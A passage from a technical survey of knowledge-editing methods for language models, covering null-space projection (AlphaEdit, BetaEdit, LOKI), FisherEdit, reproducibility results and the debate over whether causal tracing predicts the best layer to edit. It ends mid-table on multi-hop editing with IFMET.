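If the state has a component of 1 along w₁ and 5 along w₂, the swap makes them 5 and 1. Gradient descent chooses the two vectors to make o\* probable, with a penalty λ(w₁·w₂)² that encourages them to stand at right angles. (This λ is unrelated to MEMIT's.)

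SUIT uses neither the KL penalty nor weight decay, but its swap also limits how far the hidden state moves. If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, the hidden state keeps its original norm, so the change can be at most twice that norm. This allows a larger change than MEMIT's clamp but restricts its direction much more. In practice the limit is approximate, because SUIT only encourages w₁ and w₂ to be perpendicular, through a penalty.

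After 1,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B in steps of 100, SUIT's specificity was 74.2% and AlphaEdit's was 31.0%, a difference of 43.2 points. The difference was 28.9 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 18.7 on GPT-J. These figures use exact match. Under the pairwise rule, the scores on LLaMA3-8B were 84.4% and 72.7%, a difference of 11.7 points.

### The cost of tighter limits

Park and colleagues also tested each half of SUIT separately on LLaMA3-8B:

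| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| Restricted key only | 96.4 | 77.9 | 74.7 |
| Restricted hidden-state change only | 99.7 | 83.8 | 44.6 |
| Both (SUIT) | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |

Nearly all of the gain in specificity comes from restricting the key. Restricting only the key lowers generalisation by 10.8 points, and restricting only the hidden-state change lowers it by 4.9 points, but using both restrictions recovers the loss. The large improvement over AlphaEdit is therefore mainly evidence for choosing better keys, not for limiting how far the hidden state moves.

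Removing more of the key improved specificity on LLaMA3-8B, but past a certain point efficacy and generalisation fell. GPT-J was less sensitive. When Park and colleagues raised τ from 10% to 90% on GPT-J, specificity rose from 63.7% to 68.5% and generalisation fell from 94.7% to 93.1%, while efficacy stayed at about 99%. A larger penalty on the overlap between w₁ and w₂ also slightly improved specificity and slightly reduced generalisation on LLaMA3-8B.

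NAS can also reduce generalisation. At the end of the full CounterFact sequence on Qwen2.5-7B, it had lowered AlphaEdit's generalisation from 58.4% to 55.1%, while raising efficacy from 84.6% to 90.4% and specificity from 69.0% to 73.2%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one fixed length may not suit every edit and suggest adjusting it to the difficulty of the fact.

SUIT reduced generalisation more over a longer sequence of edits. After 5,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, its efficacy was higher than AlphaEdit's (95.8% against 89.7%), but the model gave the new answer for only 58.2% of paraphrases, against 69.4% with AlphaEdit. Specificity under exact match had fallen to 19.5% with SUIT and 12.8% with AlphaEdit.

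## Protecting stored facts with null-space projection

Capping the new vector limits the size of an edit, but not which other keys the weight change affects. MEMIT's penalty reduces the disturbance to the preserved keys but does not rule it out. A projection forbids the disturbance altogether, allowing only weight changes that leave the outputs for the preserved keys exactly as they were:

ΔK₀ = 0

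Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) applied this constraint to locate-then-edit methods in *AlphaEdit*. They argued that MEMIT's small disturbances add up over a long sequence of edits and eventually ruin the model. If each edit causes no disturbance, this buildup cannot occur.

### Building the projector

A direction x lies in the null space of the preserved keys if it is orthogonal to all of them, so that K₀ᵀx = 0. K₀ has 100,000 columns in AlphaEdit's set-up, so Fang and colleagues work with the smaller square matrix K₀K₀ᵀ. This matrix has the same null space, because xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx = ‖K₀ᵀx‖², which is zero only when K₀ᵀx is zero.

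1. The researcher decomposes K₀K₀ᵀ into UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and the matching eigenvalue in Λ is the total squared component of the preserved keys along each one.
2. The directions with an eigenvalue of zero become the columns of a new matrix Û. Real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues keep every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01.
3. The projector is P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P keeps its components along the chosen directions and deletes the rest.

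If the eigenvalues of the kept directions are exactly zero, then PK₀ = 0, and any update of the form ΔP satisfies (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀. Like the key covariance, P does not depend on the new facts, so it needs to be computed only once.

### Solving for the update

With ΔP in place of Δ, the penalty on preserved keys vanishes and AlphaEdit drops it. Let Kₚ hold the keys of facts inserted by earlier edits. AlphaEdit then minimises

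‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + β‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term is the amount by which the new facts miss their targets. The second is a regularisation term that keeps the update small, with β = 1 in the published formula. The third discourages changes to facts inserted earlier. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(ΔPK₁ − R)K₁ᵀP + βΔP + ΔPKₚKₚᵀP = 0

Because P is symmetric and P² = P, the terms in ΔP collect into the update that the researcher adds to W:

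ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + KₚKₚᵀP + βI)⁻¹

With the same term for earlier edits, MEMIT's formula would be RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + C₀)⁻¹. AlphaEdit changes this formula by inserting P and replacing the covariance C₀ with βI.

### A worked example

Suppose every preserved key lies along (1, 0). The null space is then the direction (0, 1), and P = diag(0, 1). As in the earlier examples, the edited key is k = (1, 1) and the wanted change in output is u = (0, 2). For a single fact with no earlier edits, the formula simplifies to

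ΔP = u(Pk)ᵀ / (β + kᵀPk)

1. The projected key Pk is (0, 1), and kᵀPk = 1.
2. With β = 1 the divisor is 2, so the update has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).
3. The output for the edited key changes by 1, half of the wanted change. The output for (1, 0) does not change.

The regularisation causes the shortfall. With β = 0.1, the edit would produce 1.82 of the wanted 2 and still leave the output for (1, 0) unchanged. In MEMIT's version of this example, a stronger edit always disturbed the common key more.

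If the second direction instead has a small eigenvalue, so that K₀K₀ᵀ = diag(4, 0.005), AlphaEdit still treats it as empty because 0.005 is below the threshold, and makes the same update. But the preserved keys have small components along (0, 1), so their outputs change, and the squares of those changes sum to 1² × 0.005 = 0.005. That is negligible for one edit, but a hundred updates in the same direction would multiply each change by 100 and the sum of squares by 10,000, raising it to 50.

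Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, give a general bound on this leak, which amounts to

‖ΔPK₀‖ ≤ ‖ΔP‖ · ‖PK₀‖

The leak therefore depends on both the size of the update and the choice of directions, so regularisation also helps to limit it.

The threshold protects stored facts less than it appears to, because it limits each direction's eigenvalue but not the sum of the eigenvalues. In LLaMA3-8B, 14,000 of the 14,336 directions could each have an eigenvalue of 0.005 and together account for a squared length of 70. The threshold's strictness also depends on how the researcher scales K₀K₀ᵀ. Summing over 100,000 keys gives eigenvalues 100,000 times larger than averaging over them, so the same threshold of 0.01 would remove many more directions.

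### Two thousand edits in sequence

Fang and colleagues inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts in steps of 100, using the lenient pairwise rule for scoring.

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 635.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 437.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622.5 |
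| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 | 621.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | 546.3 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | 618.5 |

On LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit kept working where MEMIT almost failed. On GPT-J, MEMIT also inserted nearly all the facts, but AlphaEdit had better specificity and fluency. AlphaEdit still lost 21.6 points of specificity on LLaMA3-8B and 7.6 on GPT-J, even though the projection should protect neighbouring facts. On zsRE, where the unrelated questions are easier, specificity on LLaMA3-8B did not fall (31.9% before editing and 32.6% after).

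Fang and colleagues also added AlphaEdit's projection code to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT, and report average improvements of 28.2% in editing scores and 42.7% in general ability. It is unclear how much of AlphaEdit's own lead over MEMIT comes from the projection. The team ran each baseline from its original code, and MEMIT's original formula lacks AlphaEdit's term for earlier edits. That term or the new regularisation may account for part of the lead.

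### Knowledge leakage and BetaEdit

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured how closely AlphaEdit keeps to ΔK₀ = 0. They define knowledge leakage as

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖

where V₀ holds the unedited layer's outputs for the preserved keys and Δ is the total change so far. With an exact null space, leakage would stay at zero however many edits the researcher made. Over 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily and often exceeded MEMIT's.

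The cause is that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank. Every direction then has a positive eigenvalue, and the true null space contains only the zero vector. The directions that AlphaEdit treats as empty are ones that ordinary keys use a little. (Liu and colleagues quote a threshold of 0.02 instead of 0.01.)

AlphaEdit can disturb the preserved keys more than a covariance penalty does because it treats all the directions it keeps alike. Suppose two of these directions have eigenvalues of 0.009 and 0.0001, and the edited key has equal components along both. AlphaEdit divides the change equally between them, while a covariance penalty would put nearly all of it on the second. For the same change in the edited key's output, the equal division causes 23 times as much squared disturbance to the preserved keys.

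BetaEdit restores the penalty inside the projection and extends the protection to earlier edits. It collects everything it should protect in one matrix,

C = λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₂K₂ᵀ + …

where K₁, K₂ and so on now hold the keys from successive past edits. For the current batch of keys K, the update is

Δ = RKᵀP(βI + (KKᵀ + C)P)⁻¹

The projector P is now built from the eigenvectors of C with small eigenvalues, instead of those of K₀K₀ᵀ, so it also excludes directions that earlier edits have used. Recomputing P takes a lot of computation, and Liu and colleagues suggest doing so every 1,000 edits. Each refresh can remove up to 1,000 more directions, so 10,000 edits could use up most of the 14,336 available in LLaMA3-8B.

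BetaEdit was tested by inserting facts one at a time and scored under the stricter top-answer rule. Every locate-then-edit baseline was given a term for earlier edits, so the comparison is fairer than the original one. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact.

| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
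| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

With the term for earlier edits, MEMIT's penalty kept working through more edits than AlphaEdit's projection on two of the three models. BetaEdit lasted longest on all three, but it did not preserve neighbouring facts especially well. On LLaMA3-8B, specificity fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% after 10,000 edits.

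On LLaMA3-8B, removing either of BetaEdit's two parts reduced efficacy to zero by 5,000 edits, while on GPT-J it lowered efficacy by less than a point at that stage. Adding the refreshed projector to MEMIT, PMET and EMMET kept all three working through 10,000 edits, so a projector that also covers earlier edits seems useful whichever editing formula it is used with.

The term for earlier edits may matter even more. In another test on the same three models, efficacy after 2,000 edits was between 95.6% and 98.0% with the term and zero without it. Liu and colleagues also prove that the term reduces the total change to the weights, as long as no two updates oppose each other. They warn that this condition can fail when several edits concern the same subject.

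### Projection or regularisation?

*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much P contributes to AlphaEdit. In LLaMA3-8B, P was almost the identity matrix, because only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the threshold. The paper also compared AlphaEdit with and without P at the same regularisation strength. Efficacy, generalisation and specificity were nearly the same either way across most of the strengths tested.

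Changing AlphaEdit's regularisation strength, β, had a much larger effect. With β = 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude during the sequence and the edits failed. With β at 0.001 or above, the updates stayed bounded. The exact value mattered little between 0.001 and 1, where the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points on LLaMA3-8B, 1.6 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.4 on Olmo-3-7B.

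If P is close to the identity, AlphaEdit's update is close to

RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + βI)⁻¹

This is MEMIT with a term for earlier edits and a uniform penalty in place of the covariance. Outside a few dozen forbidden directions, it ignores how much ordinary text uses each direction. In the worked example for ROME, the uniform rule disturbed the preserved keys more than the covariance rule did.

The forbidden directions are also the ones that ordinary keys use most, so removing them may still help. One ablation by Yang and colleagues amounts to AlphaEdit without its projector at β = 0.001. It scored 72.2% on specificity in LLaMA3-8B, while AlphaEdit with the projector and the same β scored 75.0%. Efficacy and generalisation were almost identical. Unless the two runs differed in some other way, the projector raised specificity by about 2.7 points.

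Lowering the threshold makes P remove more directions. When Yang and colleagues did this, specificity rose but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply, so the extra directions must also carry information that the edit needs.

Their own method, FisherEdit, drops the projector and penalises changes to individual weights according to how sensitive the model's predictions are to them:

penalty = λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²

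Fᵢⱼ is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to one weight. Yang and colleagues estimate it from 1,000 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For a small update, the sum approximates how far the edit moves the model's predictions on such text, measured by KL divergence. The approximation ignores interactions between weights, but it accounts for the layers above the edit, which the key covariance cannot do.

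After 975 CounterFact edits in steps of up to 100, both methods had at least 99.4% efficacy under the pairwise rule. Their other scores were:

| Model | Generalisation, AlphaEdit | Generalisation, FisherEdit | Specificity, AlphaEdit | Specificity, FisherEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 90.2 | 90.9 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.2 | 71.1 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 75.8 | 79.5 | 72.8 | 73.3 |

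The specificity gain on LLaMA3-8B averaged only 0.2 points over three further runs with the edits in shuffled orders, while generalisation improved by 2.5 points. On CounterFact, FisherEdit mostly helped edits carry over to paraphrases, although it is meant to protect existing knowledge. It did better at protection on RippleEdits, which also tests other facts about the edited subject, raising Olmo's specificity from 33.4% to 42.3%. FisherEdit took 18 minutes to prepare, compared with almost 11 hours for AlphaEdit on the same graphics card.

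### Reproducing AlphaEdit on other models

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the official code on the original three models. Efficacy, generalisation and specificity came within about two points of the published figures, but the scores for generated text did not match. On LLaMA3-8B, for example, the consistency score was 3.4 instead of 32.4. Part of the problem was a text-generation function that mishandled prompts of different lengths. Replacing it brought the unedited models' scores closer to the published ones, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the remaining fault lay in the code or in the edits.

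They then made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each of five other models:

| Model | Efficacy before | Efficacy after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 87.1 | 66.5 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 15.3 | 91.7 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 12.8 | 45.3 | 86.1 | 55.2 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 46.4 | 48.9 | 54.5 | 49.7 |

The method failed on Gemma2 and Phi3. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Phi3's combined weight matrices prevent the code from finding the right key. But even before editing, Phi3 scored close to 50%, about what random guessing between true and false objects would give. A working model should do much better, so the test may have been faulty.

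Gemma2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state. This cannot break the protection of stored facts, because if W's output for a preserved key is unchanged, the rescaled output is also unchanged. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that rescaling breaks the mathematics of the projection, but it is more likely to interfere with inserting the new fact, since the method assumes that a change in W's output reaches the hidden state unaltered.

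Further tests covered other behaviours and ran to 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, LLaMA3-8B's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, with a sharp drop after about 5,000 edits. XSTest checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests while answering harmless ones that sound unsafe. LLaMA3-8B's XSTest score was also stable until about 5,000 edits and then dropped, so editing facts can eventually alter a model's safety behaviour.

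GPT-J's efficacy was 99.8% after 2,000 edits, fell to 48.3% after 5,000 and recovered to 97.8% after 10,000. The recovery is difficult to explain, because a null space that gradually filled up would not empty again. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery was an artefact of the evaluation.

### Using the null space of the weights

K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no exact null space, but W does, because it has more columns than rows. In LLaMA3-8B, W turns a key with 14,336 entries into an output with 4,096, so there are at least 10,240 independent directions in which a key can change without affecting the output. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, confine edits to these directions:

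WΔᵀ = 0

The update then acts only on the parts of a key that do not affect the original matrix's output. Computing the projector requires no sample of ordinary text. Eskandar and colleagues report that collecting AlphaEdit's statistics for LLaMA3-8B took about 56 hours on one A100 graphics card.

LOKI trains the weights directly by gradient descent instead of computing a new value and solving for the weight change. It projects each gradient into W's null space and limits the size of the update. It also selects layers separately for each fact, using a measure of statistical dependence to favour those whose internal activations depend strongly on the model's final state and weakly on its input. In LLaMA3-8B, these were mostly later layers.

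To justify the projection, Eskandar and colleagues prove that the null space of the keys seen in training lies inside the null space of W. Each training step changes W by a product of an error vector and a key, so training adds nothing in directions that no key uses. The proof holds only if the initial weights also contribute nothing in those directions. To extend the result to the finished model, they assume that its keys resemble those it had during training, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

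Even so, the theorem does not guarantee that stored facts are protected. It shows that W maps to zero every direction in which the keys have no component, but protection would require the keys to have no component in any direction that W maps to zero. If the keys have at least a small component in every direction, as Liu and colleagues found, the theorem holds trivially and offers no protection. The approach does have some empirical support. In layers 4 to 8 of LLaMA3-8B, W's null space was closer to AlphaEdit's than a random space of the same size was, at distances of 2.4 to 3.2 compared with 3.7 to 5.0.

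After 1,000 successive zsRE edits to LLaMA3-8B, LOKI reached 91% efficacy, 87% generalisation and 88% specificity, compared with 76%, 88% and 65% for AlphaEdit. The ablations suggest that the projection mattered a great deal. When Eskandar and colleagues trained the layers AlphaEdit uses, without LOKI's other components, adding the projection raised specificity from 20% to 85%. Unlike AlphaEdit's near-identity projector, LOKI's removes the 4,096 directions that W uses.

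However, the zsRE specificity score barely measures how edits affect similar subjects, and LOKI did worse than AlphaEdit on some other tests. After 75 edits to GPT-J from a dataset of recent facts, LOKI's specificity was 81% and AlphaEdit's was 97%.

### What an exact projection would protect

If K₀K₀ᵀ had a large exact null space, AlphaEdit's theorem would guarantee that an edit leaves one matrix's output unchanged for every sampled key and any weighted sum of those keys. If every token in a passage had such a key in every edited layer, the model would process that passage exactly as it did before the edit.

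The projection protects keys, and all the facts about a subject share one key. To change the Space Needle's location, Pk must be nonzero for the Space Needle's key k, which leaves that key at least partly unprotected. The projection therefore cannot protect the model's recall of the building's architect.

The theorem also covers only a single editor's updates. Sugawara and Okada split 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten editors and merged the results with an existing method that weights each update by its keys' covariance. Each editor's update stayed inside the null space, but the weighting mixed the directions, and the part of the merged update outside the null space had up to 14% of the update's total length. Efficacy was 79.7%, compared with 97.1% when one editor made all the changes. Simple averaging would have kept the merged update inside the null space.

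Null-space projection exactly protects facts about a neighbouring subject missing from the sample only if that subject's key is a weighted sum of sampled keys. Sampling more text protects more subjects but leaves fewer directions free for the edit. In LLaMA3-8B, 14,336 linearly independent keys leave none.

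## Experiments that edit other layers and other tokens

Most of the methods described so far change MLPs in early or middle layers and take their keys from the last subject token, mainly because causal tracing found strong effects there. Testing whether this is the best place to edit requires editing at other sites.

### Evidence for the traced site

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL at each combination of layer and token, taking the key from the chosen token. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalisation and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was highest at layer 18, next to the centre of the MLP effect in their traces. Keys from earlier or later tokens gave poor generalisation, poor specificity or both.

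The way keys form would explain this. An edit at "Space" instead of "Needle" also affects other names that begin with "Space". At tokens after the name, the key also depends on the wording of the prompt, so a paraphrase can produce a different key that the edit doesn't affect.

Meng and colleagues also edited attention by fine-tuning the query, key and value weights of every head in layer 33, near the centre of attention's effect in the traces, with the change to each weight capped at 0.001. They compared this model with one edited using ROME, after both edits had moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Both models placed the tower in Rome when given the original prompt. When the prompt asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the ROME model's output described it as the symbol of Rome, while the attention-edited model's output described it as a symbol of France. They concluded that late attention governs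 which word comes next, while the middle MLPs recall the fact.

That comparison changes both the editing method and the site of the edit. In their main CounterFact test, constrained fine-tuning of an MLP also failed on about half of paraphrases, so fine-tuning may account for some of the attention edit's weakness.

For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues compared edits to five sets of MLP layers in GPT-J, four in the region with strong tracing effects and one in the late layers. Editing the late MLP layers worked considerably worse, and so did editing early or late attention. However, late MLP edits could fail regardless of where the model stores its facts, because few attention layers remain above them to carry the new information from the subject to the last token of the prompt.

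### Predicting edit success for individual facts

These experiments compare averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether a fact's own trace predicts how well editing that fact at a given layer will work.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J could complete correctly and edited each one with ROME at nine layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Layer 6 was their default for ROME. They measured success by how far the edit raised the probability of the new object, as a share of the largest possible rise:

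rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

An edit that raises the probability from 2% to 51% scores 0.5. The traces restored MLP outputs five layers at a time. The tracing result for each layer is the share of the lost probability that came back at the token where restoration had the largest effect.

If facts were easiest to edit where tracing finds them, the two measures should rise together. At layer 6 their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict the rewrite score across all nine layers:

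| Information used | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the trace adds 0.1 percentage points.

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28, so most of the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from the failure of edits there. The figure does not show that choosing layer 5 over layer 13 matters much, and scores this close to the maximum leave little variation for tracing to predict.

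Paraphrase scores are a better test because they vary more within each layer. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of their variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. This increase is larger than the one for the rewrite score, but still very small.

The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, when Hase and colleagues measured traces only at the last subject token, and when they set MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. They also considered whether facts might be spread across so many layers that any edited layer would hold part of them. The tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers for 74 of the 652 facts, but even for these, tracing added only 0.2 points.

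The best layer also depends on the aim of the edit. To measure essence drift, Hase and colleagues had the unedited model continue "{subject} is a", then measured how much less likely that text was under the edited model. Edits at later layers generally caused less drift, mostly the reverse of the trend for the other scores.

### Four altered editing problems

Tracing adds noise to the subject and measures how well the true answer is recovered, while inserting a false fact uses a clean subject and promotes a false answer. Hase and colleagues designed four other editing problems to test whether any of these differences explained the lack of correlation between tracing results and editing success.

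For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the ordinary edit raises the probability of "Sweden". The variants have different goals:

- **Tracing Reversal** raises the probability of whatever the model answers when the subject is noisy.
- **Fact Erasure** lowers the probability of "Spain".
- **Fact Amplification** raises the probability of "Spain" further.
- **Fact Forcing** raises the probability of "Spain" when the subject is noisy, which is the closest match to tracing.

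The experiments used ROME, MEMIT on five layers, and constrained fine-tuning on one or five layers. The table shows how much of the variance in the rewrite score, in percentage points, tracing explained beyond what the choice of layer explained.

| Problem | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
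| Fact Erasure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact Amplification | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The clearest link was for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues attribute this link to the noise added to the subject, because changing the target answer, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, made little difference. But even here, the choice of layer explained 63% to 70% of the variance, and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by causal tracing. Fact Forcing also has little practical use, because there is no need to edit a model's answers about a subject whose name is obscured by noise.

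For Fact Erasure, tracing added at most 0.3 points. This is more surprising, because knowing where a model stores a fact should help in removing it.

### Why early and middle layers work anyway

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what many other layers contribute. For example, a large enough change at layer 6 can outweigh information the model adds at layers 16 to 20. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

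ROME's search for the new value makes this more likely because it can find a vector that works at a layer that never stored the original fact.

This explanation is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable, but the two teams disagree about how surprising that would be. Meng and colleagues based their conjecture on a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues. Hase and colleagues cite the same study for the opposite point, that arbitrary swaps of layers badly damage a model. Both could be right if only neighbouring layers are roughly interchangeable.

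### How averages can agree when individual predictions fail

Consider two facts and three layers, with invented numbers:

| | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Average tracing effect | 30% | 45% | 10% |
| Edit success, either fact | 90% | 95% | 60% |

Tracing can identify the wrong layer for an individual fact even when the average tracing effect ranks the layers in the same order as edit success. For fact A, the tracing effect is larger at layer 5 than at layer 15, but editing works better at layer 15. At layer 5, fact A's tracing effect is five times fact B's, yet edits to the two facts work equally well.

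Meng and colleagues' sweep and Hase and colleagues' regressions are compatible. In the sweep, edits generalised best in roughly the region where the average trace is strongest, while the regressions show that a fact's own trace gives almost no further information about which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues also accept that tracing helped reveal the importance of the last subject token, where ROME works best on average, but they did not test whether traces predict the best token for individual facts.

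Even on average, tracing effects do not always correlate strongly with editing success across layers. Park and Jo compared the two in the diffusion models they studied. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked at layers far beyond those with strong tracing effects.

An individual trace may also be too unstable to guide an edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. For the Space Needle, two similar prompts gave layers 18 and 14. These are only two facts, but an edit has to work for every wording, and if the traced layer changes with the wording, it cannot be the right choice for all of them.

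Choosing a separate layer for each fact may bring little benefit. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used the corrected version of ROME to edit facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. On CounterFact, editing at the single layer reached 98.7% efficacy in GPT-2 XL and at least 99.9% in the other two models, compared with 100% when using the best layer for each fact.

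The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies:

| Model | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 89.0 | 82.6 | 68.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 93.0 | 85.4 | 68.2 |

The comparison favours the best single layer, because Datta and colleagues chose it using results on the test facts. But they also found that layers chosen on separate data worked well on new facts. To avoid trying every layer, they propose Layer Gradient Analysis, which estimates the best layer from gradients for the old and new answers. The choice of layer clearly matters on WikiBio, but tracing was a poor way to choose it.

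### Optimal edits at random sites

If edits succeed at many layers, a successful edit is weak evidence that a model stores anything at the edited site. Wang and Veitch (2025) give an example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, though theirs concerns truthfulness and attention heads rather than individual facts and MLPs.

They worked with Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier method, they trained a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. They edited a head by adding the average difference between its outputs for truthful and untruthful answers.

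With these edits, the selected heads improved the model's answers far more than 16 random sets of 16 heads did (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). The random sets often had no noticeable effect.

Wang and Veitch then trained the edits instead of calculating them from averages. They optimised a small weight change to favour truthful answers over untruthful ones and allowed it to act only through the chosen heads. Editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training all the heads, but editing 16 random heads often did too, so the earlier difference had come largely from a poor edit.

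They next tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five individually matched the result of training all the heads, and none of the five had a particularly accurate classifier. The strength of each edit could depend on the outputs of every head in the same layer, so each site was slightly broader than a single head. Still, several unrelated heads could control the same behaviour.

The selected heads kept a small advantage when Wang and Veitch scored the model's probabilities for fixed multiple-choice answers instead of the text it generated. The heads might therefore have some special connection with the knowledge stored in the model, though Wang and Veitch do not consider this rigorous evidence.

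ROME is more like their trained edits than their simple ones, because it optimises a new value for each fact. A successful ROME edit at layer 18 therefore doesn't show that layer 18 held the fact unless equally well-optimised edits fail elsewhere. The ROME sweep gives fairly good evidence of this for tokens, but Hase and colleagues' results show that it is much harder to establish for layers.

### Deeper layers for questions that combine facts

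Some researchers edit other layers or tokens because an edit at the usual site can fail when a question refers to the subject indirectly. For example, after an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford, the model outputs "Hartford" when asked directly, but still outputs "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship.

In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in GPT-J. The second question never mentions Spain, so the model has to work out the country first. They converted the hidden state at the last token of the prompt into scores for vocabulary words. Information about the unnamed subject ("Spain") peaked at layers 15 to 17, before the answer peaked at layers 21 to 24. When the question named the subject, there was no earlier peak.

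Zhang and colleagues then altered the hidden state to lower the scores of the unnamed subject's tokens. Doing this at layers 17 to 19 reduced the probability of the answer, while lowering the score of an unrelated token had no significant effect. A similar test on MLP outputs pointed to layers 17 to 21. They concluded that the model recalls the second fact at the last token, using deeper MLPs that ordinary edits don't change.

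To test this, they edited GPT-J with PMET and asked it questions that combined two facts. The model answered 64.3% of the questions correctly when the edited fact came first in the chain, but only 2.9% when it came second.

Their method, IFMET (Interpretability-Guided Furtherance Model Editing in a Transformer), makes two edits for each fact:

1. The first is an ordinary PMET edit to the shallow MLPs, using a prompt such as "The capital city of Spain is".
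2. The second changes deeper MLPs, using a prompt that reaches the same fact indirectly, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". The extra fact about Barcelona can come from Wikidata or from the model itself.

On MQuAKE-3K, a set of questions that combine two to four facts, a model edited with IFMET answered 31.0% correctly when prompted to reason step by step. Accuracy was 18.1% with ROME, 17.0% with PMET and 12.3% with MEMIT. When the edited fact came at the end of the chain of facts, accuracy was 35.2% with IFMET and 11.9% with PMET.

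IFMET also has an advantage unrelated to depth, because it trains on indirect prompts and the other editors do not. Zhang and colleagues built these prompts from the facts in MQuAKE-3K itself, which may have made the test easier. Their ablations on a related set of questions help to separate the two effects:

| Method | Accuracy on combined questions | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| PMET | 15.9 | 88.2 |
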